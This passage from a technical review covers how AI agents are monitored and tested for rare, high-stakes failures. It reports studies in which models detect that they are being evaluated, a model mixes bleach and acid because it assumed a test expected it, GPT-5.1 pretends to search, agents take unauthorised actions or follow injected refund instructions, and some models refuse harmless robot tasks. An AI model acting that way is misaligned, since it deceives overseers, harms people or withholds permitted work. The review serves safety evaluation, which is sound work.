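In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on predicted failures improves the results of language-model agents. They trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it would rate a random failing run as more likely to fail than a random successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%.

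Such interventions rescue some runs and disrupt others. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that it rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot test on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. This agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test, adding warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 points.

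If an agent fails only once in 100,000 runs, an intervention that rescues every failing run raises the success rate only if it spoils fewer than one successful run in 100,000. An intervention that works on an unreliable agent may therefore be unsuitable for a reliable one, although this limit is too strict when the failure is a catastrophe, which is much worse than an unfinished task.

### At which step does help change the result?

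In *From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026), Li, Duan and colleagues tested every step of a run instead of only those a detector had flagged. They used 1,864 runs by two agents that operated simulated apps, did household tasks or shopped online. After each step except the last, they inserted advice and let the agent finish. The advice came from the agent's own reflection, a critic, a stronger model, or notes on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, which they compared with 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty.

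In the app tasks, uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but it was a poor guide to which steps needed help. The best measure for identifying those steps was the model's own estimate of the probability that its step was correct. Even so, its ranking of the steps in a failed run had a median correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by how much the notes helped. This measure was among the worst at detecting failing runs for one agent, and for the other it tended to rate failing runs as less uncertain than successful ones.

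Luck may partly explain why the correlation is weak. The number of endings suggests that the researchers tried each kind of advice only once per step, and an agent given the same advice again can get a different result by chance.

The first mistake was also a poor guide to when advice would help. In runs that advice could rescue, a judge typically placed the first error in the last third of the run, while advice helped most in the middle. The best steps also differed across the four kinds of advice, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. So there may be no single critical step, because the best moment for a stronger model to take over can differ from the best moment for a reminder.

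Li and colleagues got better results by training a monitor on the measured effects of advice. The monitor combines all 14 uncertainty measures and limits how often it disturbs successful runs. Across 12 settings, it raised scores by an average of 7.8 points. For one agent on the app tasks, success rose from 69.0% to 73.4% with this monitor, but only to 69.3% with one trained only to predict failure.

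Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, instead had a supervising model read the run so far and answer yes or no to whether it should intervene. They used the probability of "yes" as the score. With about one intervention per task, an untrained supervisor raised a search agent's average score on seven question sets from 42.7 to 44.5.

They then trained the supervisor by trying several interventions from the same state, running each to the end repeatedly, and comparing the results with runs without an intervention. The supervisor learned to rank states by how much intervention changed the outcome, and the agent's score rose to 49.4. Training also improved the advice itself, so better timing doesn't explain the whole gain. But the trained supervisor gained the most per intervention when it intervened rarely, while the untrained supervisor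 gained little per intervention at any frequency. This suggests that the trained supervisor had learned to pick good moments.

In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at about a quarter of turns lowered the average score by 1.0 point. Intervening at every handover between agents lowered it by 7.1 points. The trained supervisor raised the score by 3.9 and 5.3 points. An untrained supervisor therefore seems unreliable at choosing when to intervene, even when it is a more capable model than the agent it supervises.

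### Scores available before the action, and only in hindsight

To prevent an irreversible mistake, a score must be available before the action takes effect. Several of the most accurate measures aren't.

| Score | When it is available | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between Q-values | Before the action | A learned value function |
| Safety margin | Before the action | A quick score and a table of earlier replays |
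| Violation forecast of Zolfagharian and colleagues | During the run | Q-values and recorded violations |
| Language-model uncertainty | Once the model has written the action | The model's word probabilities |
| Loss from random actions | After simulating what follows | A simulator that can restore states |
| Decisive failure step | After a failed run | Reruns and the right action at each step |

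Li and colleagues insert their advice only after the scored step has taken effect. That can work if the step was a wasted search, but not if it deleted a backup. For risky commands, a developer could compute the uncertainty after the model writes the command and pause before running it.

The *decisive failure step* in the last row comes from *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which defines it as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with the ideal one would turn failure into success. Finding it means rerunning the task from different points with corrected actions. Asking a language model to find it by reading the transcript works badly, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) puts the best accuracy on the Who&When benchmark at about 14%. In that paper's example, a customer-service agent issues a refund because of instructions hidden in a message. The agent had already decided on the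 refund one step before the refund command that looks like the mistake.

Hindsight can still help with later runs. Both October 2026 studies measured what interventions achieved in past runs and used the results to train a monitor that works while an agent is running.

### With a simulator, with a value function, and with neither

A developer whose simulator can return to saved states should measure criticality directly and use the results to check any faster score. The check has to include low-scoring states, because any critical states the score missed would be among them. Random sampling will usually miss the rarest critical states. A sample of 1,000 of the delivery robot's steps has only about a 1% chance of including a crossing, so the developer also needs to start simulations from varied and unusual situations.

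A developer who has a learned value function but no simulator can use the gap between Q-values to decide, with little compute, which states to review or train on first. The developer won't know the method's recall, and the Beamrider results suggest that it could miss half of the losses or more. A small gap is therefore a poor reason to exclude a state from testing.

Many language-model agents that act on live systems have neither. Uncertainty can suggest that a run is going badly, but it is little help in finding which step to correct. For irreversible actions, a fixed rule seems safer than a score. For example, requiring human approval before any backup is deleted will catch every deletion that the system recognises as one, however confident the model is. But someone has to think of the dangerous action in advance to write a rule for it.

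## What do these methods miss?

Importance sampling can give a precise-looking estimate that is badly wrong if the agent also fails somewhere the tester doesn't know about.

### A hazard the tester doesn't know about

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes passes a loading bay where lorries reverse without seeing the robot, but the tester knows only about the rail crossing. One run in 1,000 includes the loading bay, and the robot causes a crash there in 1% of those runs. None of those runs includes a rail crossing. The loading bay and the crossing then each account for one crash in 100,000 runs, so the true crash rate is two in 100,000.

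The tester repeats the earlier test of 20,000 runs, half with a staged crossing and half drawn from ordinary runs without one. About 100 runs end in a crash at the crossing, and each of these has a weight of 0.002. The ordinary runs pass the loading bay about ten times, but the expected number of crashes there is only 0.1. The possible results are:

| Loading-bay crashes in the test | Chance | Typical estimate per 100,000 runs |
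| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.5% | 1 |
| One | 9% | 11 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 21 or more |

The average estimate is 2, the true rate, so the method is unbiased. But about nine testers in ten would report half the true rate. The rest would report at least five times the true rate, because a loading-bay crash has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a crash at the crossing. The rare overestimates offset the common underestimates, as in the driving example with cut-ins and hard braking.

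The reported error can be far too low, because the tester calculates it from the spread of results in the sample. If the sample contains no loading-bay crash, the reported error is about 10%, but the real relative error is about 160%, because the loading bay accounts for 99.9% of the variance. Reducing the real error to 10% would take 5 million runs, as many as plain sampling needs. Running plain sampling in parallel, as Uesato and colleagues recommend, doesn't help much either, since it takes 300,000 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loading-bay crash.

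Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. Let X be drawn from a standard bell curve, and suppose the agent fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ. The tester knows only about the failures at X ≥ γ, so draws test cases from a bell curve centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But the estimate settles near the probability that X ≥ γ, and the reported error very probably stays modest.

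With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, for example, nearly 98% of failures are in the bottom region. The proposal reaches them about once in a trillion draws, so the tester's estimate would be about 1/44 of the true value. A defensive mixture would fix this, because one ordinary case in 740 falls in the bottom region. The mixture works less well for the loading bay, where crashes are rare even in ordinary runs.

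### Proposals that cover every failure region

If the tester knew every region where the agent fails, the proposal could include a component for each one. Arief and colleagues build on the older idea of a *dominating point*, the most probable failing case in its part of the failure region. A proposal with a component centred on every dominating point is guaranteed to need only slightly more runs as failures get rarer. That guarantee no longer holds if the proposal leaves out a dominating point.

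A tester usually can't list the dominating points for a neural network. The method that Arief and colleagues propose, Deep-PrAE, therefore estimates an upper bound on the failure probability:

1. Run a first batch of tests, using any method that finds failures.
2. Treat a new case as safe only if it is milder in every respect than some case the agent passed. Count everything else as a possible failure.
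3. Train a network to draw a smoother boundary around the possible failures, and set its threshold so that it calls nothing safe that step 2 doesn't.
4. Search for the dominating points of this enlarged failure region, one at a time, until none are left.
5. Centre part of the proposal on each point, and estimate the probability of the enlarged region by importance sampling.

The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability can't be below the true failure probability μ. Sampling noise could still push the estimate down, but the method limits this risk:

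P(estimate < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ,

where the tester chooses the tolerance ε and the risk δ.

Deep-PrAE was tested on a problem with two variables and two dominating points, where the failure probability was as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ in one version. It was compared with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the proposal to the worst cases found so far. With a single bell curve as the proposal, the cross-entropy method found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Another method, which reaches rare failures in stages, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper bound was valid every time, even though its first batch of cases came from the flawed single-curve method.

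In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) extended the tests to a problem with infinitely many dominating points, in which the agent fails beyond a certain distance in any direction. Cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 and 75 components all underestimated a failure probability of about 1.2 in 100 million. Deep-PrAE again gave valid upper bounds. In a random-walk problem, its bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

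Another simulation had an automated car follow a human driver who sped up and slowed down unpredictably. Checking whether the car's crash rate was below one in 100 million was estimated to take about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. However, plain sampling never produced a crash, so the bounds could not be compared with the true rate.

The guarantee depends on step 2, which assumes that making a safe case milder never makes it dangerous. This is plausible when one car follows another, since harder braking by the car ahead is generally more dangerous. Arief and colleagues checked the assumption by plotting crashes for pairs of variables drawn from five of the 15, with the rest held fixed. The plots support the assumption but can't establish it for all 15 variables together.

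The assumption would be harder to defend for the robot in Tallinn. If an illuminated advertisement confuses it at dusk but not in full darkness, then neither darker nor lighter conditions are always safer. The method also requires that the distribution of test cases be known and not have heavy tails. If the test has no variable for the loading bay, the bound doesn't cover crashes there.

Later methods make different trade-offs. The bound by Dietrich and colleagues needs only a cap on the importance weights. For the 20,000-run test, it is about 87 crashes in 100,000 runs, which is valid despite the loading bay but more than 40 times the true rate. The much tighter limit of 1.4 in 100,000 assumed that crashes happen only at crossings, so it would be below the true rate with the loading bay included. The state-dependent proposal distributions by Delecki and colleagues were more accurate on long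 runs but have no comparable guarantee of coverage.

Researchers can also measure coverage directly. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) defines it as the share of known failures that have at least one generated failure nearby. This helps compare methods on a benchmark, but a tester with a new agent doesn't have the complete set of failures needed to calculate it.

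### Harm that builds up

Sometimes no single decision matters much, but the total harm is large. Suppose an agent edits a document 1,000 times, and each edit damages 0.03% of what is still intact. By the end, it has damaged about 26% of the document. A careful edit and a careless one differ by at most 0.03% of the document, so every measure based on single actions would rate all 1,000 states as unimportant, and testing individual edits wouldn't reveal the problem either.

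*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test of 19 language models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the strongest models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end. The models made sparse, severe errors that compounded, so a good detector of critical edits might have prevented much of the damage.

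Conversations are a better example of gradual harm. In pilot experiments for *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which studies mental-health conversations, models tended to refuse an extreme request made at the start but were more likely to cross a boundary late in a conversation that escalated slowly. A tester who started with the extreme request would conclude that the model is safer than it is.

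Monitoring one step at a time has the same weakness. *TRACE* (2026) points out that actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination, and proposes collecting evidence from the whole run before judging it. On *HINTBench* (2026), a set of 596 recorded agent runs, models were reasonably good at identifying risky runs but much worse at finding the risky step. It therefore makes sense to judge complete runs in addition to testing critical states.

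Evaluating a whole run is less useful for preventing harm than for detecting it, because the harm may be done by the time the run ends. One option is to keep a running total of the damage, such as the share of a document that an agent has altered, and require approval once the total passes a limit. This requires a measure of harm that can be meaningfully summed across steps. According to *SafePred* (2026), existing tests mostly check for immediate violations and include few delayed or cumulative harms.

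### Costs that the reward leaves out

A Q-value accounts for a harm only if the developer included it in the reward. Suppose the delivery robot can stay on the path or cut across a flower bed, and its reward depends only on whether the parcel arrives on time. If both routes are fast enough, the Q-values are equal and the choice has a criticality of zero. If the flower bed is quicker and the robot is running late, the choice becomes critical, but training teaches the robot to take the harmful route. Giving this state more weight would make the robot learn to do so sooner.

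A similar problem arises when developers judge language-model agents only by task success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checks for unauthorised actions such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included a violation. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% across the other kinds of task. Among models that completed tasks at similar rates, violation rates differed by a factor of up to 4.7.

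Those results suggest recording harmful side effects separately from success and building a criticality score from each. Another remedy is to ask people which states matter. In Spielberg and Azaria's original proposal, a human trainer could supply the score. A trainer might mark the flower bed as important even though the reward ignores it. Both remedies still depend on someone recognising the harm.

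### Hazards outside the test environment

Importance sampling can make an event more common only if the simulator can already produce it. If the delivery robot's simulator has no loading bays, even 5 million runs will miss the crashes there.

The form of the test can also matter for language models that control robots. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models 11 laboratory and household tasks in which a harmless instruction leads to harm because of something in the scene. In one, the only free place to put a knife is a child's toy box. The tests ranged from a chat question about what a robot should do to full control of a simulated arm. All versions contained the information needed to spot the hazard.

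The models chose the harmful action in 14% of chat tests and 47% of tests with the simulated arm. These figures include cases where a model refused but then complied when the operator insisted. The three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable change overall. In the knife task, the models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 single-answer tests, but in 69 of 120 tests where they controlled the robot step by step.

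The simulated arm may not match a real one, and Alt plans to repeat the tests on a physical robot. The wording of a text log can also change the result. In one task, a "mug" is only a picture on a monitor, and trying to grasp it damages the screen. The text log described the mug as on the screen, and most models took this to mean that a real mug was standing on the monitor. The models made the harmful attempt in 50 of 60 runs with the text log and 30 of 60 with camera images.

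A developer can look for such mismatches by running an agent already in use through the simulator and comparing the results with its real record. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4. They calculate that a perfectly realistic environment would have cut their largest forecasting error from a factor of 21 to a factor of about 2.5. This check works only for misbehaviour common enough to count, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no real rate to compare with.

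### Critical states move after retraining

Suppose the developer trains the delivery robot heavily on crossings, and it learns to avoid them by driving past the loading bay. It now passes the loading bay in two runs per 1,000 instead of one. The crossing test finds no errors because the robot never enters a crossing on its own. But the true crash rate is still two in 100,000, and all the crashes now happen at the loading bay.

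This problem may help explain why OpenAI's usual difficult prompts predicted changes in misbehaviour so poorly. Those prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They are still useful for checking that old failures haven't returned, but they are a poor guide to a new model's weaknesses.

It also can't include a kind of failure that has never occurred. GPT-5.1 was the first of these models to use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues report that an automated review of simulated conversations would have found this before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they looked for in hindsight.

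The situations an agent meets can change even when the agent isn't retrained. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Developers should therefore update the list of critical states regularly and test a random sample of recent situations as well as the listed states.

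### Agents that recognise a test

Importance sampling assumes that an agent acts the same way in a staged situation as in a real one. Suppose a language model takes a destructive action in 1% of real cases but only 0.1% of staged ones, because it detects that it is being tested. The estimated rate will be a tenth of the true rate, and more runs won't correct this, because the importance weights adjust only for how often the situation occurs.

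*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each closed developer did best. These scores measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

Tests can be easy to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on simple clues, such as exam-style questions. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

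Some evaluators have discarded results because a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic did not report full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes because Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

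The effect on behaviour is less clear. In Alt's robot tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have both raised suspicion and been the easiest to refuse. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably being tested and was probably expected to mix bleach with acid, so it mixed them.

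Artificial tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. So testers can't assume the true rate is higher than the measured one.

The most promising response is to build tests from real interactions. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Alt took the simpler step of having each robot do one or two ordinary tasks before it met the hazard. High-stakes states are harder to make realistic, because a situation that almost never occurs in ordinary use may look suspicious however carefully the tester stages it.

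### What concentration does to training

Heavy weights on rare states can make a large training set behave like a tiny one. The effective sample size introduced earlier, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², gives a rough idea of the damage. A developer who records a million steps of the delivery robot gets about ten crossings. If ordinary steps have a weight of 1, the results are:

| Weight on each crossing | Crossings' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
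| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001% | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 93,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 12 |

The method in the last row weights each step by how serious a mistake would be. The robot can still learn from the ordinary steps, but ten recordings of railway crossings dominate its training. A network could memorise the lighting and traffic in those ten scenes without learning how to cross a railway. Showing the crossings more often instead of weighting them has the same drawback, since each recording would appear about 91,000 times in every million training steps.

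These methods can also weaken routine skill. In He and colleagues' experiments, the specialists for two sets of robot-arm tasks failed more often on their own than the original policies did.

These methods may also make an agent reluctant to act. Alt checked for this by removing the hazard from each scene, for example by replacing a knife with a wooden spoon. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra almost never did anything unsafe, but when controlling the robot they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. When a hazardous scene also had a safe way to do the task, the two GPT models still declined or stopped to ask 84% of the time.

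These results show a trade-off between already trained models, but they don't show that concentrated training caused it, because Alt did not train the models or vary their training data. Some tasks also went unfinished after a failed robot movement, and some caution was reasonable, such as asking where to pour a liquid. Testing the explanation would require training otherwise identical models with different shares of high-stakes examples.

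The usual remedy is to mix in unweighted data. If crossings get half the total weight, as in the third row of the table, ordinary driving gets the other half, up from 9% under full cost weighting. But the effective sample size is still only 40, because mixing doesn't add crossings. Capping the weight at 1,000 keeps far more of the data useful, though crossings then get only 1% of the total weight.

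Mixing randomly chosen scenarios into training may not fully protect routine skill either, since the specialists trained by He and colleagues had also practised on such scenarios. Their gate preserves routine skill by leaving ordinary situations to the original policy, provided the risk score is reliable. But if a critical state gets a low score, it goes to the original policy, which lacks the extra training.

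More varied critical examples would address the underlying shortage. With 1,000 different crossings among a million steps, giving them half the total weight would raise the effective sample size from 40 to about 4,000. The developer could also pair each crossing with a similar scene where it is safe to go, so that a robot that learns to stop at every railway track would do badly in training.
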